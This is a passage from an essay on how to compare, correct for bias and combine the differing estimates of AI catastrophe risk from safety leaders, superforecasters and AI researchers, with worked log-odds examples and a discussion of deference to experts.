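The experts' odds of extinction were initially nine times the superforecasters', and about six times when both groups assumed AGI by 2070. Agreement about AGI would therefore close only about a sixth of the gap in log-odds. When powerful AI was instead defined by an economic boom, the experts' conditional estimate was 3% and the superforecasters' was still 1%, so agreement would close about half the gap. These are medians from different questions, only 23 experts answered, and the definitions of extinction varied slightly, so the true share could be less than a sixth or more than half.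 Still, most, or at least much, of the disagreement seems to be about what happens once powerful AI exists.

The 2023 adversarial collaboration supports the same conclusion. Its sceptical and concerned participants gave nearly equal chances of powerful AI by 2100 but differed greatly on the chance of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute found that neither side would change its views much in response to near-term economic effects or progress in many AI capabilities, which are the subjects of most resolved forecasts.

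Forecasts from LEAP's experts show how much an error about capability could matter for people who already take the risk seriously. In the panel's ninth survey, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Someone who was sure progress would be slow, and then learned it would be rapid, should therefore multiply their odds of catastrophe by about five. Most errors are smaller. If we leave out the panel's middle scenario, a person who raises their chance of rapid progress from 10% to 50% should raise their estimate of catastrophe from 2.8% to 6%, which slightly more than doubles the odds.

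Capability might matter more than these figures suggest, because even in the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant by 2030 and has the rest of the century to improve. Someone who had expected AI to stall altogether would have to revise their estimate more. The effect is also larger in the short run. The experts' estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 rises from 0.08% to 1%, more than twelvefold.

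Estimates of risk haven't always risen with expectations of progress. In 2022 the median AI expert in the tournament gave a 5% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2050. In 2026, after years of faster progress than almost anyone expected, LEAP's median expert gave the same event a 1% chance if progress to 2030 is slow and 5% if it is rapid. People can therefore expect much faster progress than forecasters did in 2022 without giving a higher estimate of catastrophe. The two panels recruited different people, so the comparison doesn't show that anyone became less worried.

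The popular inference still has some merit, because a forecaster who assumes that the world changes slowly will tend to give a low chance of powerful AI and also a low chance that it overturns human control. Evidence that forecasters set the first chance too low is therefore some evidence that they set the second too low. But the tournament's superforecasters expected too much change in climate technology, so they don't underestimate all change, and their LEAP counterparts quickly revised their view of AI's impact in response to new evidence.

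Forecasts about capability and danger are also hard to separate. The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration expected centuries to pass between AI matching people at most kinds of thinking and AI displacing them as the main force shaping the future. If AI far exceeds human ability within a few years of matching it, the sceptics will have been wrong about capability again, but the split above would have counted that error as part of their view of the danger.

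A few forecasts come closer to testing danger directly. The worried forecasters in Epoch AI's analysis gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" in 2025, and it did. Many had doubted that AI could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. People already inclined to worry therefore underestimated a dangerous ability, though helping with weapons is still some way from causing a catastrophe.

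Forecasts about how governments respond would test another part of the disagreement, but only if the groups expect different responses. In LEAP's ninth survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count as restricting an initial release because Anthropic had already released them. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a probability of 50%, so the outcome won't show which group understands the danger better.

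## How to weight an estimate given who made it

No group has yet shown that it judges the danger of AI better than the others, so a reader can't simply adopt the most reliable group's number. A reader can still make the estimates comparable, correct them for likely bias and combine them:

1. Restate the estimates so that they answer the same question.
2. Decide how each group's social environment most likely affected its number: through selection, peer influence or reporting.
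3. Set a range for the size of that effect.
4. Adjust the group's odds by a value from within the range.
5. Count people who share sources as fewer people than they are.
6. Combine the groups.
7. Change the assumptions and see how far the result moves.

### Making estimates comparable

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists p(doom) figures for well-known people, from 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Many of them give no time frame, and "doom" can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or any existential catastrophe. Their figures therefore differ partly because they define doom differently, not only because some are more alarmed than others.

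Survey estimates should be compared with the same care, because respondents were asked different questions. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The safety leaders' 25% and the AI researchers' 5% also cover permanent disempowerment. If, as assumed earlier, a quarter of the outcomes they had in mind would end in extinction, their figures for extinction alone become about 6% and 1.3%.

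The quarter is a guess, but using it cuts the safety leaders' odds from nearly 90 times the superforecasters' to about 17 times. That removes more than a third of the gap in log-odds without assuming any bias. A reader who skipped this step and attributed the whole gap to groupthink or complacency would correct far too much.

### Choosing a correction

The right correction depends on how the environment affected the estimate. If people publicly report a different number from the one they believe, the best remedy is to use an anonymous estimate instead. If their peers changed what they believe, the ideal starting point is their estimate from before they joined the group, but few such records exist. The Harvard audience's odds rose by a factor of about 1.3 in one evening, and years among like-minded colleagues could have a much larger effect.

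Selection is harder to correct for. In the earlier model of entry into AI safety, the joiners' odds of catastrophe were about 20 times the typical person's, and the difference could reflect either random error or better understanding. Their odds could therefore reasonably be divided by anything from 1 (no correction) to 20, and the estimates alone don't narrow that range.

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they combine studies of unequal quality. *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* sets out a formal procedure in which assessors identify each study's likely biases, estimate a range for the size of each, and adjust the study's result. Less rigorous or less relevant studies count for less. The procedure also averages the adjusted results of several assessors, so that the answer doesn't depend on one person's judgment.

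Outside evidence about the size of a bias is scarce even in medicine, but researchers there sometimes have it. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* describes a series of analyses that corrected observational studies because separate research had found that the median study overstated a treatment's effect by 30%. In another case, researchers studying passive smoking and cancer used official reports to estimate how much misclassifying smokers had distorted each study.

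For AI catastrophe, we have nothing as good as the 30% figure. The correction for superforecasters is a little better grounded than the one for safety leaders, because the superforecasters' forecasts of AI progress turned out too low. In the earlier calculation, a higher chance of human-level AI nearly tripled their estimate of extinction. That suggests multiplying their odds by about 3, although part of this corrects for old information rather than for their social environment. For the safety leaders, dividing their odds by 3 is a moderate choice from a very wide range.

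The correction applies to odds because multiplying a probability can push it above 100%. Tripling a probability of 60% would give 180%, whereas tripling its odds gives a probability of 82%. The safety leaders' 25% is odds of 1 to 3, and dividing those odds by 3 gives 1 to 9, or 10%.

Adjusting an estimate to correct for bias makes sense only if the reader knows the direction of the bias. If a forecaster seems unreliable but could be wrong in either direction, it is better to leave the number unchanged and give it less weight.

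### Why 59 colleagues may count as two

Surveying more people helps cancel their individual errors but not the errors they share. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limit on their precision is often remarkably low.

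The simplest case has n forecasters who are equally accurate. Each one's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if everyone makes the same error. The variance of their average is:

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of k independent forecasters would have a variance of σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent forecasters that the group is worth:

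k = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, the 59 safety leaders polled in February 2026 count as about two independent people (59/30). The next table applies the formula to the three groups at several values of ρ.

| Group | Number of people | Worth if ρ = 0.1 | Worth if ρ = 0.3 | Worth if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety leaders | 59 | 8.7 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Superforecasters | 88 | 9.1 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
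| Published AI researchers | 1,321 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

If the correlation between group members' errors is ρ, the group is worth at most 1/ρ independent forecasters, however large it grows. When ρ is 0.5, two forecasters whose errors are unrelated are slightly more informative than 59 colleagues, or even 59,000. Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, reaches the same general conclusion and recommends either producing experts with relatively independent opinions or allowing for the dependence when combining them. A survey organiser who can collect another hundred replies would usually learn more by surveying a new community than by enlarging the sample from an old one.

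The formula also gives a reason not to weight groups by headcount. Pooling all 1,468 people in the table would give the AI researchers 90% of the weight. If the correlation (ρ) is 0.1 or more in every group, the three groups are worth nearly the same, so equal weights are more reasonable. But published researchers work in many countries and institutions, and their errors may be less closely related than those of people who attend the same summit. If ρ is only 0.02 among the researchers, they are worth about 48 independent people and should get most of the weight.

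Nobody can measure ρ for AI catastrophe, because measuring forecasters' errors requires knowing the truth. The correlation of their errors on questions that have already resolved is only a rough substitute. Wide disagreement within a group doesn't show that ρ is low, because a shared error shifts everyone's estimate without changing the differences between them. Half of the safety leaders gave estimates between 14% and 50%, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.3 in log-odds. If ρ is 0.5, their shared error also has a standard deviation of about 1.3. The whole group's odds could then easily be four times too high or too low, and polling more safety leaders would not reduce that error.

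### Combining the three groups

For a worked example, take the medians as originally stated: 25% from safety leaders, 5% from AI researchers and 0.38% from superforecasters. These groups answered different questions in different years, so the results only illustrate the arithmetic. In log-odds the three estimates are −1.10, −2.94 and −5.57. The general formula is:

combined log-odds = sum of weight × (stated log-odds − estimated bias)

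The weights add up to 1. With equal weights and no correction, the combined log-odds are −3.20, which is a probability of 3.9%. The middle column of the next table shows how this estimate changes under different assumptions. The last column shows the results of a rival method, which averages the probabilities instead of the log-odds.

| Choice | Average of log-odds | Average of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
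| All three groups, no correction | 3.9% | 10.1% |
| Divide the safety leaders' odds by 3 | 2.7% | 5.1% |
| Multiply the superforecasters' odds by 3 | 5.5% | 10.4% |
| Both corrections | 3.9% | 5.4% |
| Leave out the superforecasters | 11.7% | 15% |
| Leave out the safety leaders | 1.4% | 2.7% |

In log-odds, each correction alone changes the result by less than half, and the two together cancel exactly. Leaving out a group changes the result much more, to 11.7% without the superforecasters or 1.4% without the safety leaders.

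Leaving out a group has the same effect as correcting its estimate to match the average of the others. That means dividing the safety leaders' odds by 24, or multiplying the superforecasters' odds by 35. Few people would openly propose a correction that large, but an article makes one implicitly if it quotes only people who work on AI safety or only forecasters with tournament records. A reader who takes the most severe view of selection and divides the safety leaders' odds by 20 also comes close to leaving them out.

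The choice of weights also matters, though less. Counting the superforecasters twice gives 2.2%, and counting the safety leaders twice gives 6.4%. The three groups differ so much that the standard error of their average is 1.3 in log-odds, or a range of about 1% to 13%. Three groups are too few for a dependable standard error, but that range reflects the uncertainty better than 3.9% alone.

The choice between the two columns is also disputed. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the last column. If one of several experts has taken everything into account, the others add nothing useful, and you can't tell which expert is the good one, the right response is to average their probabilities. Averaging log-odds can also produce probabilities that don't sum to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and three experts each give a different outcome a 50% chance and the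 other two 25%. Averaging their log-odds gives every outcome 32.5%.

Averaging log-odds also gives extreme answers a lot of influence. If a fourth forecaster joined the example and said one in a billion, the average of log-odds would fall from 3.9% to 0.05%, while the average of probabilities would fall from 10.1% to 7.6%. A single answer of zero would make the log-odds result zero whatever everyone else said. Starting from each group's median, as the example does, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

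Several commenters on the essay replied that averaging log-odds, or taking the median, has done better on forecasting questions with known answers. One of them simulated experts who look at the same developing evidence at different times. Averaging log-odds usually did better in the simulation because the more extreme forecasts tended to come from experts who had looked later and knew more.

The answer therefore depends on why the groups disagree. Averaging log-odds is better if each group is reading the same evidence with some noise. Averaging probabilities is better if the groups have rival pictures of how the world works and one is roughly right. The disagreement over AI looks more like the second case, since months of shared evidence and debate barely changed anyone's view, and that is a reason to take 10.1% as seriously as 3.9%. The evidence from resolved questions favours log-odds,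 but it comes mostly from events much less strange than human extinction.

Both methods also assume that the forecasters mostly share their evidence. If two experts each reach 25% from separate evidence, someone who knows both pieces should say 50% if the experts started at 10%, but 10% if they started at 50%. Nobody knows where AI forecasters started or how much of their evidence overlaps. Averaging their estimates is a reasonable compromise only because most of the arguments are public.

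### Whose judgement to rely on

Since the choice of groups matters so much, readers need a reason to include some people and leave out others. One approach is to defer to forecasters with good records. Superforecasters have forecast accurately on many questions, and nobody chose them for their opinions about AI. A bad record can also be a reason for caution, and Ben Garfinkel cites Yudkowsky's failed predictions as one in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*. Garfinkel worries in particular about newcomers who defer to a few famous people without knowing how varied opinion in the field is.

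The main objection is that none of these records is about catastrophe. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions had no detectable relation to their estimates of long-term risk.

Deferring to specialists has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Specialists know the technical work and have seen the arguments, and in the tournament they predicted AI progress better than superforecasters did. Sarma and colleagues list direct knowledge of the field as the main strength of expert surveys, but they consider the lack of any track record on human-level AI the surveys' most important limitation.

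Specialists also disagree. In 2025 a quarter of LEAP's experts gave about an 81% chance that AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem by 2040, and another quarter gave only 30%, a tenfold difference in odds on a fairly concrete question. Deferring to specialists on extinction also requires deciding who counts as one, because people who publish AI research give a much lower estimate than the safety leaders, who study AI catastrophe.

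A reader can avoid that choice by averaging widely. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Gregory Lewis, 2017) defends a strong version of this policy, in which you give your own view no more weight than that of any other equally capable person. In his example, Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees and have discussed all the evidence. Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40% sure. An outsider who knew only this would say 60%, having no reason to trust one over the other. Adam and Beatrice know this too, so each of them should also say 60%. If Adam stays closer to 80% because he finds the shape of the leaves convincing, he counts the leaves twice, since he already considered them in reaching 80%.

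Lewis thinks you should defer almost entirely to people who know more than you, as someone with a sundial should defer to an atomic clock, but still allow for social influence. For example, Lewis gives the existence of God a probability of about 10% after largely discounting two groups of believers. Most religious people did not reach their belief independently, and philosophers of religion may have entered the field because they already believed. Both discounts also apply to people who work on AI safety, and to any other profession that people enter because of their views.

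Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Against Modesty's Bailey*, agrees that other people's opinions are evidence but rejects the rule that you may not depart far from expert consensus unless you can name specific information the experts lack. One commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty* objects that widespread deference gives anyone who wants to corrupt expert opinion more reason to try. Another describes a simulation in which people take turns guessing a cow's weight, each combining their own observation with the crowd's average so far. People were most accurate individually when the crowd's average counted for about 78% of each guess. Above that, the group learned so slowly that everyone benefited less.

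Lewis's answer to the last problem is that people can track both their impression, which reflects only their own reading of the evidence, and their belief, which also takes account of what others think. They should publish the impression, because averaging beliefs counts some people's evidence several times. Hardly any AI surveys collect the two separately, so nobody knows how much of the safety leaders' 25% reflects respondents' own assessments and how much reflects deference to their peers.

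More basically, Lewis's policy works best where it is clear who the experts are. Where experts disagree, he advises having little confidence in any answer, and where a field is badly divided, he calls the advice a counsel of despair. The field of AI catastrophe is badly divided. Wide averaging still produces a number, but the example shows that it depends on which groups the averager invited.

The last option is to judge the arguments directly. Some people have to do this, because if everyone deferred, no one would discover that the consensus was wrong. Lewis agrees, and in the discussion he credited the rationalist community, the online movement that took up AI risk early, with "one big win" on AI, though with little else. Judging the arguments also lets a reader notice when the original basis for an estimate has weakened. According to Garfinkel, Yudkowsky recalls putting the chance of doom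 at around 50% in the early 2010s, when the case relied heavily on AI improving very suddenly. Many researchers have since stopped finding that premise convincing, but someone who had deferred to the estimate would have had no reason to reconsider it.

The objection is that most people judge such arguments badly. Lewis compares them to a student who learns in an introductory economics class that a minimum wage must destroy jobs and concludes the question is settled. Professional economists know that argument and are still divided, so they presumably know something the student doesn't. A newcomer who finds the case for AI catastrophe unanswerable, or finds a one-line refutation of it, is in much the same position. Newcomers' impressions also depend on whom they happened to hear, so judging the arguments directly doesn't free anyone from social influence.

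For a reader outside the field, averaging across several communities seems the best of the four, because each of the others relies on a qualification that nobody has shown to matter for this question. Readers who have studied the arguments can add their own impression as one more estimate. They might also form it in more than one way, for instance by multiplying the probabilities of separate steps and then by comparing AI with earlier technologies. *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* (Winkler and Clemen, 2004) found that averaging different methods can improve accuracy just as averaging different experts can, with diminishing returns in both cases. Specialists should spend more time on the arguments, since everyone else's averages depend on someone having studied them.

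### When the correction is the bias

Every step of this method lets people steer towards the answer they want. Someone who thinks the risk is tiny will easily find reasons to suspect safety leaders of groupthink, and someone who is frightened will find reasons to call superforecasters complacent. Lewis admits that his own method has the same flaw, because people can use judgements about who is independent and who is selected as "fudge factors" to reach a conclusion they already hold. In the example, a person could defend any estimate from 1.4% to 15%.

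Yudkowsky, who thinks experts often fail in predictable ways, similarly warns in *Living in an inadequate world* that a careless critic who looks for failure in a profession will find it "whether or not it's there". The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne goes further, according to a review in The Philosopher, and suggests that other people may seem biased to you because you tend to overlook your own biases.

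Estimates should sometimes be corrected, because leaving them alone also requires an assumption, probably a false one, that every bias is zero. A few precautions make it harder to correct only the estimates one dislikes.

The first precaution is to apply the same test to high and low estimates, for example by imagining the numbers swapped. If safety leaders had said 0.38% and superforecasters 25%, would you still distrust the safety leaders for working among people who agree with them? Lewis has a further test for anyone who wants to dismiss a group of experts: "How are you better?" A poor record is a reason to dismiss them only if yours is better, and ideological bias only if it affects you less. A sceptical engineer who dismisses safety researchers because their friends are alarmed should therefore consider whether most of the engineer's own friends are sceptical. Even experts with a flaw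 you don't share may be better informed than you are, and if you do discredit one group, another may still know more than you.

The same test can justify different corrections for different groups. The two factors of 3 in the example cancel because they are equal, but equal factors can look fair even when the evidence for them is unequal. If good evidence showed that safety leaders' odds were ten times too high and superforecasters' were about right, it would be a mistake to correct both by the same factor.

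It also helps to write down the groups, weights, correction factors and averaging method before calculating the result. Most people who would do this already know roughly what each group estimates, so a stricter version would use assessors who don't. They would read a description of each group's setting, including how people join, who pays them and whether they answered anonymously, with the group's name and estimate removed. They would then judge how far such a setting might push an estimate and in which direction.

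Using several assessors who disagree about AI gives some protection against bias, even when they know the estimates they are adjusting. If a sceptic would divide the safety leaders' odds by 9 and a safety researcher would leave them unchanged, averaging the two on a log-odds scale divides the odds by 3. This works only if the assessors give their honest opinions, and an assessor who expects to be averaged with others has a reason to exaggerate. Taking the median of five or more assessors would reduce that incentive.

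Anyone who publishes a corrected estimate should publish the uncorrected one too. In the example, a fair report would give 3.9% with no correction, 2.7% after reducing the safety leaders' odds, 5.5% after raising the superforecasters', and the results with each group left out in turn. It would also give the 10.1% that comes from averaging probabilities. A reader who thinks 3 is the wrong factor can then use another, which isn't possible if only the corrected figure is published.
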